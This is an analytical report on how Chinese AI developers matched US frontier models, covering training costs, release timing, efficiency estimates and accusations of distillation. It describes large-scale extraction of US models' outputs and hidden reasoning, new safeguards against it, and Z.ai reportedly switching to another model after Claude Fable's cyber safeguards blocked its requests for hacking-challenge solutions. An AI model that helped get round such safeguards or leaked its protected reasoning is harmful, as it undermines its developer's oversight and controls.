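The $5.6 million figure understates the cost of V3, but the $1.6 billion figure for servers overstates it, because the servers last for years and are used for many projects. Chip time gives a better comparison. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek's servers included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which could supply 175 million chip hours a year. V3's final training used 1.6% of that. At $2 per chip hour, the full year would cost $350 million. If DeepSeek had used a tenth of that time for research on V3, the research would have cost $35 million, about six times as much as the final training.

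Staff costs are also larger than the headline figure. Even at an illustrative average of $100,000 each, 150 employees would cost $15 million a year. One of V3's main features, multi-head latent attention, took a team several months to develop, according to SemiAnalysis.

High-Flyer funded DeepSeek with its own money because outside investors saw no business model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. Few start-ups are so well funded, so DeepSeek's low published costs don't show that a developer could match US models on a small budget.

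### How one model helped build the next

DeepSeek had already tested latent attention and its mixture-of-experts design in V2, almost eight months before V3 came out. It had also published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, in an earlier paper on mathematics. Epoch AI concludes that DeepSeek developed most of R1's ingredients gradually during 2024, and that most of the difficulty was in getting a good base model.

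DeepSeek also used its older models to help train R1. An updated V2 wrote programs that generated test cases for competitive programming problems. V3 rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more readable form and judged answers that a simple rule couldn't check. It also compared pairs of answers to produce 66,000 examples for a model that scores helpfulness. DeepSeek reused part of V3's training data for R1 as well.

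R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 198 hours and cost $202,000. It raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. A developer without a base model like V3 couldn't have achieved that gain for the same amount.

DeepSeek's investment also helped other developers. The company trained four of Alibaba's small Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on 800,000 examples prepared during its work on R1, and released the resulting models. It also released R1's parameters, so any developer could use R1 to generate similar examples. A later Chinese model may therefore have benefited from spending that doesn't appear in its own developer's accounts.

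### Other developers

MiniMax's published figure covers even less of the development cost than DeepSeek's. The company reported $530,000 for M1's reinforcement learning, which used 512 H800s for three weeks. Before that, it had continued pre-training an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The model has 46 billion active parameters, so this took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. If MiniMax used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did for V3, the extra pre-training cost about $3.4 million. That is more than six times the published figure, and it still excludes the cost of the original model.

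Developers in both countries normally spend much more on research than on the final training run, as Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai showed. SemiAnalysis makes the same point about Anthropic, which needed to raise billions from investors even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only tens of millions of dollars to train.

Alibaba can pay for its models with money from its other businesses, as High-Flyer did for DeepSeek. It designs its own AI chips and aims to have 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times. Those data centres will also serve Alibaba's cloud customers, so the target is weak evidence of how much the company spends on Qwen. Alibaba was first to match a US record more often than any other Chinese developer, which is consistent with its steady investment.

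The cost of the first Chinese model to match a given US frontier model also understates what China spent on that match. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that dozens of Chinese companies are building competitive models, so the failure of one or two wouldn't remove China from the frontier. The base rate counts a match by any of these companies, so the corresponding investment includes spending by every company that tried.

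### Can a fast release be a response?

A large model takes months to plan, train and test. When a Chinese developer releases one a few days after a US model, it must have started work long before the US release. The Allen Institute stresses that its own training schedule assumes an established recipe, and that any substantial new research idea could make the schedule much longer.

V3's final training alone would have occupied its 2,048 chips for 57 days, so DeepSeek must have started it by about 30 October to release the model on 26 December 2024. V3's training data ended in July, which suggests that preparations began even earlier.

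| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 |
| July 2024 | V3's training data ends |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| 30 October 2024 | Latest likely start of V3's training |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1-Lite |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI releases a version of o1 for developers |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
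| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |

R1 was well under way before OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek had shown R1-Lite 15 days before o1 came out, and by late December it had already used an R1-type model to train V3. R1 itself came out 46 days after o1, and 34 days after the developer version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days in total, so the computing for that stage would have fitted into either gap.

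It is harder to say whether R1 was a response to o1-preview. Training V3 and R1 took about 69 days of computing in total, and R1 was released 130 days after o1-preview, so DeepSeek could in principle have done all of it after seeing OpenAI's model. The design of V2 and the July data make this unlikely for V3, which took 95% of the chip hours. It is more plausible for the reasoning stage, because that stage was short and OpenAI had just shown with o1-preview that such training worked. SemiAnalysis thinks DeepSeek replicated OpenAI's method quickly because early gains from reasoning training took little compute. DeepSeek most likely built the base model in parallel and developed at least part of the reasoning stage in response to o1-preview.

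Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a clearer case of parallel work. Moonshot released it within seven weeks of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If K3's pre-training took roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP, as its size suggests, the run would have occupied V3's cluster for about 130 days. Pre-training K3 in the week after GPT-5.6 Sol's release would have required about 38,000 H800s, and doing so in the 49 days after Opus 4.8's release would have required about 5,500. Newer chips would reduce these numbers, but Moonshot also needed time for preparing data, post-training and testing. It must have planned K3 before any of the three US models came out.

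Moonshot could still have reacted in smaller ways, such as adjusting the last weeks of post-training, choosing which benchmarks to publish or moving the release date. But the seven-day gap between K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol measures the difference between the two companies' schedules, not how fast Moonshot can copy a US model.

Anthropic and Moonshot were both working on new models in the first half of 2026, but Anthropic had a stronger one much earlier. Its staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview 142 days before Moonshot released K3.

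The argument is weaker for matches on the ECI, which usually take about half a year. The two US records that K3 newly matched, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, were both more than five months old. Moonshot could have started the final training after those releases, so K3 may have been partly a response to them. A developer can respond even sooner by updating an existing base model, because post-training may take only weeks.

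Some close release dates are also coincidences. Chinese developers released at least 11 notable models between late January and the end of August 2026, or about one every three weeks. Even if they ignored US schedules, one of them would often release a model soon after a US company did.

### Heavy spending without a match

Earlier investment alone doesn't reliably produce the best models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times as many chip hours as DeepSeek's V3, for comparable or worse results. Meta released its model about five months earlier, so some of the difference is ordinary progress. If efficiency improves 3× to 10× a year, five months explain a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. The remaining factor of four to seven is extra spending that didn't give Meta a better model. xAI's Grok 3 is a similar case.

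Large budgets didn't guarantee a frontier language model in China either. Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent maintain their own model families, and ByteDance uses the largest known Chinese cluster abroad, but none of the three was first to match any of the 15 US records. Their money may still have been well spent. The count includes only the first company to match each record, and ByteDance's best-known AI system, Seedance, makes videos, which the ECI doesn't measure.

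The success of two newcomers is weak evidence that a long history of investment isn't necessary. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which reached the top three on the model marketplace OpenRouter within the month. Xiaomi, which started its MiMo series in 2025, accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic within a year. But LongCat 2.0 was probably not Meituan's first attempt, judging by its version number, and both companies had large businesses to pay for their research. OpenRouter's rankings also measure how much customers use a model, which depends on its price as well as its ability. Neither company was first to match a US record in the September data.

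## How much was due to learning from US models?

Several Chinese developers have very probably trained their models on US models' answers, a practice called distillation, but nobody outside the companies has measured how much this raised their scores. Distillation can quickly improve the reasoning and coding of a model that is already good, but it can't supply a strong base model. It is a more plausible explanation for the 2026 releases than for the earlier cases in which Chinese models matched US ones.

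### Outputs, papers and proof that something works

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it questions and trains its own model to predict the replies one token at a time. The stronger model is the teacher and the other is the student. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(token)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. A customer usually sees only the text the teacher chose. A developer with the teacher's parameters could learn more from each reply, because it would also see the probabilities of all the tokens the teacher could have written instead. The teacher can also grade the student's own answers, and the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

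Rivals can learn from published research without querying a model. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer design, and OpenAI researchers published the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later simplified into GRPO. DeepSeek also built on a paper from Meta when it trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead. Moonshot's MuonClip extends Muon, an optimizer that the US researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024.

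US developers also learn from Chinese work. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 to reason with GRPO and added several changes from DAPO, a variant that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025. It also trained Olmo 3 on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose licence permits this. Outsiders know less about what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have adopted, because those companies publish little about their training.

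A rival can also benefit just from knowing that a method works. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that o1's scores rose with more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, but it didn't publish the training method. Other developers could then invest in the same approach with much less risk. A company can prevent this kind of learning only by keeping its results secret.

### The accusations

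Early in 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect US models' outputs for distillation, according to Just Security. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million unauthorised exchanges with Claude.

A second report in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), added Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts since early July to extract the hidden reasoning that its models write before they answer.

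| Source | Chinese developer | Claimed scale | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | not stated |
| | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not stated |
| | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
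| | Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot (part of the activity) | 16,000 requests | 24 and 25 July |

The US government made the same accusation in broader terms. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in April that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match US ones at a fraction of the cost.

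On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

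In the newest accusation, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported on 28 October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, the report cites people with direct knowledge and names two models that benefited, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash released on 17 October.

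The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer learned. Many of the exchanges attributed to Z.ai cleaned up reasoning text the company had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. If so, tests run through those companies' own services may have partly measured Claude, but tests run on downloaded copies of the models would not be affected.

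### Denials and outside evidence

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said then that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot and DeepSeek didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about Astra. Z.ai didn't immediately answer questions about another accusation from Anthropic in October.

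The Chinese embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. After the September advisory, Beijing said that many AI companies use distillation and accused the US of seeking a monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. That reply defends distillation in general, but the US agencies had specifically accused the companies of getting restricted capabilities through unauthorised access.

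IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) points out that no independent party has published server logs or training data that would settle the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own interests in the dispute. Both compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses distillation to argue for the chip controls it has long supported.

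An outside study, reported in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*, found that K3 reproduced Claude's and GPT's reasoning far more readily than comparable open models did. This makes it likely that Moonshot trained K3 on such reasoning, but it doesn't show how much the training improved K3's abilities.

Anthropic's accusations include specific models, dates and volumes, and partly match those made by OpenAI and the government. Several Chinese developers therefore probably distilled US models on a large scale in 2026. Claims about how much this helped them have much less support. Anthropic says distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, but it gives no figures.

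### What a student model can gain

DeepSeek's R1 paper compares reinforcement learning with learning from a teacher model, although both teacher and student were Chinese. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other only to imitate the 800,000 examples prepared during the work on R1.

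| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation only | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |

The copy trained to imitate R1 did better on every test than the one trained by trial and error. It closed 78% of the gap between that copy and R1 on AIME and 66% on LiveCodeBench, but only 43% on GPQA Diamond. A small model may therefore learn more by imitating a stronger model than by trial and error, at least in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

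Even a small set of examples from a US model can be enough to catch up on some tests. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6%, which is less than two questions lower on the 30-question test. But on GPQA Diamond, the Qwen model scored 56.6%, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview.

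*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but not its knowledge. The models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and were trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers and similar data. Human raters judged their answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training examples hardly covered, including tests of factual knowledge, imitation closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding examples.

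The three studies are consistent if imitation mainly teaches a model to use what it learned in pre-training. Qwen2.5-32B had learned a lot of mathematics in pre-training, and the examples showed it how to work through a problem at length. The base models of 2023 had learned less. The reasoning text matters because an answer alone gives a student model little to imitate. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic considers reasoning transcripts the most valuable data for distillation.

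The volumes also suggest that distillation affects mainly the later stages of training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens of Claude's text, the total would be 151 billion tokens, or about 1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, it would be about 10%. The student's developer also needs its own chips. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer obtains and on the compute available to train it.

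### Is distillation the main reason?

The companies and the US government think distillation matters a lot. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped develop Olmo 3, disagrees. In August he judged that distillation was not the major factor in Z.ai's progress. He based this partly on Z.ai's own account of GLM-5.3, in which the company credits more reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring), more varied tasks and more compute. He argues that nobody can simply distil such environments, the systems that run them or the methods for combining them. He gives more weight to Z.ai's skill and to how quickly it releases finished models.

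Anthropic's September report weakens part of this argument. It says Z.ai used Claude to write training tasks, solutions and tests, and to grade its models' outputs. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments. If so, a US model helped build the environments that Lambert treats as Z.ai's own work. Z.ai's staff still had to choose useful tasks and run the training, and a developer without those skills would gain much less from Claude.

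Lambert also says that US data companies legally sell to Chinese developers, who may be buying many of the same training environments that US laboratories use. He stresses that the size of this trade is very uncertain. Using the same environments can make a Chinese model resemble its US rivals even if it did not learn from their answers.

Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, agrees with Lambert about K3. She told DW in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that much of its success was due to talent, infrastructure and resources. She also compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests without fully understanding the subject. K3's weak mathematics is consistent with that comparison, but a developer that chose to concentrate on coding would also have produced a model with weak mathematics.

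On this evidence, calling distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy overstates its role. A developer with a weak base model couldn't have reached the frontier by distillation, and the developers that matched US records all trained their own large base models. Distillation could still have decided some close cases. Most matches took around half a year, so even a one- or two-point gain in ECI could have brought them forward by a month or more.

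### GPT-4 and o1

Chinese developers took 451 days to match GPT-4, even though customers could collect its answers from the spring of 2023 and those answers included its reasoning whenever a user asked for it. This suggests that access to a model's answers is not enough to make it easy to match. Chinese developers lacked a comparable base model, and perhaps few of them tried distillation on a large scale.

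OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users only a summary, so Chinese developers couldn't easily copy the most useful part of its output. DeepSeek still released its R1 model 130 days after o1-preview. The experimental R1-Zero had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without examples from a teacher model.

DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. The company acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contain AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the software company Hugging Face, couldn't completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs. But other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested to him that DeepSeek hadn't needed them.

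The US agencies date DeepSeek's distillation to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That is early enough to have affected V3 or R1. Final answers from US models could, for example, have improved R1's writing or general knowledge. The proof that long reasoning improves answers probably helped DeepSeek develop R1's reasoning more than any text it could have collected from o1.

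### The releases of 2026

Some of the reported activity came too late to explain particular matches. OpenAI detected the surge in requests on 24 and 25 July, after Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July. Only the low-volume activity from the beginning of July could have contributed to K3, and Moonshot had little time to use it. The Claude exchanges are a more plausible source, since Anthropic reported millions from Moonshot before the end of February and more between May and July. Kratsios also said in late July that the government had information that Moonshot distilled K3 from Anthropic's models.

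Most of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges also came too late to help it match US models. Qwen 3.6 Plus matched GPT-5 on 31 March, before the period Anthropic counted, and Qwen3.7-Max matched Gemini 3 Pro on 19 May, in the first weeks of that period. Anthropic says the campaign helped train both model families, so Alibaba must have collected some of the data earlier, but the published total doesn't show how much.

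GLM-5.3 is the case where the alleged distillation most closely matches the model's gains. According to Anthropic, Z.ai built hacking challenges from public data on software flaws and collected solutions from another US company's best model. It had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because of Fable's cyber safeguards. GLM-5.3 then made large gains in cybersecurity. Z.ai's own post-training also produced some of these gains, but its effect is hard to separate from that of distillation because the post-training included the US model's solutions.

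K3.1 Pro is a test of how far distillation from the strongest available teacher can go. By Moonshot's figures, it beat Astra by more than seven points at command-line work. Imitation alone would not normally make a student that much better than its teacher, so Moonshot must have added something, either its own reinforcement learning or examples from other models. K3.1 Pro was far behind Astra in scientific work. If Moonshot did rely heavily on Astra, either K3.1 Pro gained little of Astra's scientific ability or Moonshot asked Astra mostly about programming.

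No known Chinese model has matched Claude Mythos Preview, which the general public could never query and which Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil. But the lack of access probably isn't what held Chinese developers back, because no Chinese model had matched Fable 5 by 1 September either, although the public had been able to use it since June.

### The speed-up since autumn 2025

On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models have improved faster than US ones since sometime between August and October 2025. The commentator scaling01 finds this odd, because US companies have more chips, data and talent, and better models to help with the work. scaling01 first suspected a ceiling effect, since US scores are closer to the maximum of 100. After a correction for this, Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak rates of improvement than the US developers.

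Distillation could explain the difference, but scaling01 also lists four other explanations:

- Followers have an easier task because the frontier shows them which direction to take.
- The index tests visible skills that developers can easily improve with reinforcement learning.
- Moonshot and Z.ai are the two fastest-growing Chinese developers, so choosing them biases the comparison.
- The period may just have been a lucky one.

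The speed-up is weak evidence for distillation. scaling01 used it to guess when large-scale distillation had begun, so citing it as proof that distillation worked would be circular. US agencies also date DeepSeek's distillation to late 2024, which is most of a year too early to fit the speed-up.

The speed-up also does not appear on the ECI over the same period. Between 1 August 2025 and 1 September 2026, the best Chinese score rose by 12.6 points and the best US score by 15.0. Whatever made Chinese developers faster had more effect on coding and agentic work than on general ability. The alleged distillation targeted coding and agentic skills, but these are also the easiest to train with automatic checks.

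### Stronger US defences

On 12 October, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting about 90% to 99% fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning because of new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The safeguards restrict access to that reasoning, block suspicious requests and speed up bans. Anthropic puts the share of false alarms below 0.1% and says it has turned away significant revenue.

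These are Anthropic's own early figures, and they include only the distillation it detects, so some of the fall could reflect distillers becoming harder to detect. IBTimes UK reports, based on anonymous sources, that the measures pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI's models. If so, total distillation fell by less than distillation of Anthropic's models.

Chinese developers kept releasing competitive coding models in the following weeks. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 11 days after Anthropic's announcement, too soon for the new defences to have affected its training much. The first possible sign of an effect is the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 in November, which one of Reuters' sources partly attributed to such defences. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index also grew that autumn, but new US models and changes to the index could explain the increase.

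Any effect of the defences will probably take months to appear. Anthropic's September report alone attributes about 190 million exchanges to five Chinese developers, which can still train on whatever they saved. They can also learn from one another's open-weight models, including any that have already learned from US models' reasoning. This older material will become less useful as US developers release stronger models, so the defences should matter more for Chinese models trained in 2027 than for those already on sale.

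## How do the shares compare across the cases?

Efficiency explains most of DeepSeek's gain with R1, while a larger training run probably contributed at least as much as efficiency to Kimi K3's gain. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls between them. An exact split isn't possible for any of the three cases because each has at least one missing or doubtful number.

### Splitting a product

Logarithms turn effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, into a sum:

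log(gain in effective compute) = log(gain in compute) + log(gain in efficiency)

Each factor's share is its term on the right divided by the total. Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute as it did for its last model and a method that is twice as efficient. Effective compute then rises eightfold. Since log 4 is two thirds of log 8, compute's share is two thirds and efficiency's is one third.

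These shares make sense only if compute and efficiency both grew. When a Chinese developer matches a US model with less compute, compute's share is negative and efficiency's share exceeds 100%. The shares therefore work best for comparing a model with an earlier one from the same developer. A comparison with the US model shows how much more efficient the Chinese developer had to be to match it.

Benchmarks measure capability, so the method also needs a way to convert ECI points into effective compute. The US frontier gains 14 points a year. If the compute of the largest models grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 6×, those 14 points correspond to a 30× increase in effective compute, or 1.28× per point. The increase per point is 1.21× if efficiency grows 3× a year and 1.32× if it grows 10×. No source publishes the efficiency factors below. They are calculated using this conversion and are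 only as reliable as its assumptions.

### Earlier investment and the counterfactual test

Giving prior investment its own share would count the same gains twice, because investment improves models through compute and efficiency. Spending is also hard to assign to a single model. To compare research spending with final training runs at MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI had to assume that the money went into models released one quarter later.

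A counterfactual test can assess the role of investment by estimating how many months later the match would have come without it. The best Chinese ECI score rose by 12.6 points in the 13 months to September 2026. At that rate, a developer that lost one point would need about a month to make it up.

The resulting delays can't be added together. R1 needed both a strong base model and a method for teaching it to reason. If either had been missing, DeepSeek couldn't have released R1 when it did, so under the test each accounts for the whole delay.

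The answer also depends on whether the question is about a single developer or about China as a whole. Without R1, China might have matched o1-preview about three months later, since Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached R1's score 99 days after R1's release. The delay might have been longer if Alibaba relied on DeepSeek's published methods. Without K3, DeepSeek and Alibaba would have matched the same two US records about two weeks later. V4 Pro was not the first Chinese model to match any US record, so China would have matched them just as early without it.

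### GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a good example of a Chinese model matching GPT-4 because Epoch AI estimates the training compute of both, though V3 was not the first to do so. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. V3, released in December 2024, took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6.2 times less.

If the models were equally capable, DeepSeek's methods were 6.2 times as efficient as OpenAI's had been 21 months earlier. At a rate of 3× a year, efficiency would have improved by 3^(21/12), or 6.8×, over that period. On this simple comparison, V3 was slightly below that trend.

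But V3 was also better than GPT-4, scoring 136.5 in the January 2026 edition of the ECI, 10.75 points higher. With efficiency growing 3× a year, that lead corresponds to 8.0 times the effective compute. V3's efficiency gain was therefore 6.2 × 8.0, or 49×, about seven times the prediction.

That result relies on a score that includes V3's March 2025 update. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, V3 was almost level with GPT-4o. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o has an ECI of 129.8, so the original V3 may have led GPT-4 by only about four points. The table gives the result for both leads.

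| Assumed yearly progress | Predicted saving over 21 months | V3's efficiency gain, 10.75-point lead | V3's efficiency gain, 4-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.8× | 49× | 13× |
| 6× | 23× | 84× | 16× |
| 10× | 56× | 125× | 19× |

V3 beat the trend at every assumed rate with the larger lead, but beat only the slowest trend with the smaller one. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, so the size of the lead is in doubt. The comparison therefore can't establish whether DeepSeek was unusually efficient.

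Percentages mislead when compute falls, as the comparison of GPT-4 with V3 shows. If efficiency grows 6× a year and we use the larger lead, effective compute rose 13.6-fold between the two models. The base-10 logarithm of that gain is 1.13, the sum of −0.79 for compute and +1.92 for efficiency. Efficiency's share of the gain is therefore 170% and compute's is −70%.

DeepSeek looks more efficient when V3 is compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training Sonnet took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 7.9 times as much as V3, and Anthropic released it only six months before V3. Ordinary progress over six months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. If V3 was about as capable as Sonnet, DeepSeek was two to five times more efficient than the trend. However, Epoch AI rates its Sonnet estimate as speculative and its GPT-4 estimate as likely.

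### R1, V4 Pro and K3

The next table compares each model with an earlier one from the same developer. "Good" means published inputs support the figure, "fair" means it depends on one party's claim or a simple inference, and "poor" means it depends on a rough conversion or that nobody has measured the effect.

| Factor | Evidence | Rough size | How well known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1 (January 2025), compared with V3** | | | |
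| Compute | DeepSeek's chip hours and Epoch AI's estimate | 1.05–1.2× | Good |
| Efficiency | ECI gain of 2.8 points | At least 1.5× | Poor |
| Earlier investment | V3 was the base model | At least two months' delay without it | Fair |
| US models | o1-preview showed that reasoning training works | No figure | Poor |
| **V4 Pro (April 2026), compared with R1** | | | |
| Compute | Active parameters and training tokens in *DeepSeek-V4* | 2.4×, pre-training only | Good |
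| Efficiency | CAISI found it close to GPT-5 | 3–7× | Poor |
| Earlier investment | Parts of V3's design | No figure | Poor |
| US models | Alleged distillation | No figure | Poor |
| **K3 (July 2026), compared with K2** | | | |
| Compute | Active parameters known, training tokens missing | 3.3× if tokens stayed the same | Poor |
| Efficiency | Claim by Moonshot AI | 2.5× | Fair |
| Earlier investment | K2, and methods DeepSeek had published | No figure | Poor |
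| US models | Alleged distillation, supported by an outside study | No figure | Poor |

Compute accounts for at most about 30% of R1's gain over V3. The true share is probably lower, because V3's score includes the later update, which makes R1's gain look smaller than it was. Most of the rest came from reinforcement learning. The estimated two-month delay to R1 without V3 covers only the time DeepSeek's cluster needed to train V3. Developing V3's design took longer.

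DeepSeek trained **V4 Pro** on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for V3. The model uses 49 billion parameters per token, so by the usual formula, pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If V4 Pro has an ECI of about 150, as CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 suggests, compute accounts for 31% to 45% of its gain over R1.

V4 Pro also used 6.8 times less compute than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. Over that time, the trend would cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.2 to 5.2, depending on the yearly rate. DeepSeek was therefore up to three times as efficient as the trend predicts, provided its reinforcement learning used little compute.

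**K3.** The model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters, more than the 90 billion that K2's proportions would give. K2 has 32 billion, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot AI claims in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that better design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2.

Compute's share for K3 is uncertain because the model's token count is unknown. Efficiency would have mattered more than compute only if Moonshot trained K3 on fewer than about 12 trillion tokens. That would be surprisingly few, a quarter less than it used for K2.

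In the counterfactual test, losing the 2.5-fold efficiency gain would have set Moonshot back three to five points, or about three to five months. Keeping K2's active size would have delayed it by four to six months if the number of tokens had stayed the same. These delays apply to Moonshot alone, since its Chinese rivals were only two weeks behind.

Moonshot's claimed 2.5× efficiency gain also allows a rough check on the missing factors. K3 scored 11.2 points more than K2 Thinking, which corresponds to 9 to 23 times the effective compute. Dividing by the claimed gain leaves a factor of 3.5 to 9 for everything else. K3's larger size accounts for a factor of 3.3, assuming both models were trained on the same number of tokens. More data, more reinforcement learning or distillation could each explain the rest, but the published numbers aren't enough to separate their effects.

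### Did scale become more important in 2026?

Moonshot's and DeepSeek's training runs got larger in 2026. From DeepSeek's V3 to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, each of the companies' main models took between 3 × 10^24 and 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4 Pro took more than twice as much compute as any of them, and pre-training Moonshot's K3 would have taken about as much as V4 Pro even if K3 had used the same number of tokens as K2.

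*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, summarises Moonshot's reasoning. Open-weight developers had spent two years improving post-training while most of their models stayed near a trillion parameters. Moonshot expected such models to become increasingly alike and to fall further behind the best closed ones, so it decided to pre-train a much larger model.

Some outside assessments agree that size mattered. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Bank of America analysts credited both large-scale pre-training and architecture. The blogger Zvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that K3 may perform in practice about as well as one would expect from a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. He thinks distillation from Claude explains part of that performance, but nowhere near all of it.

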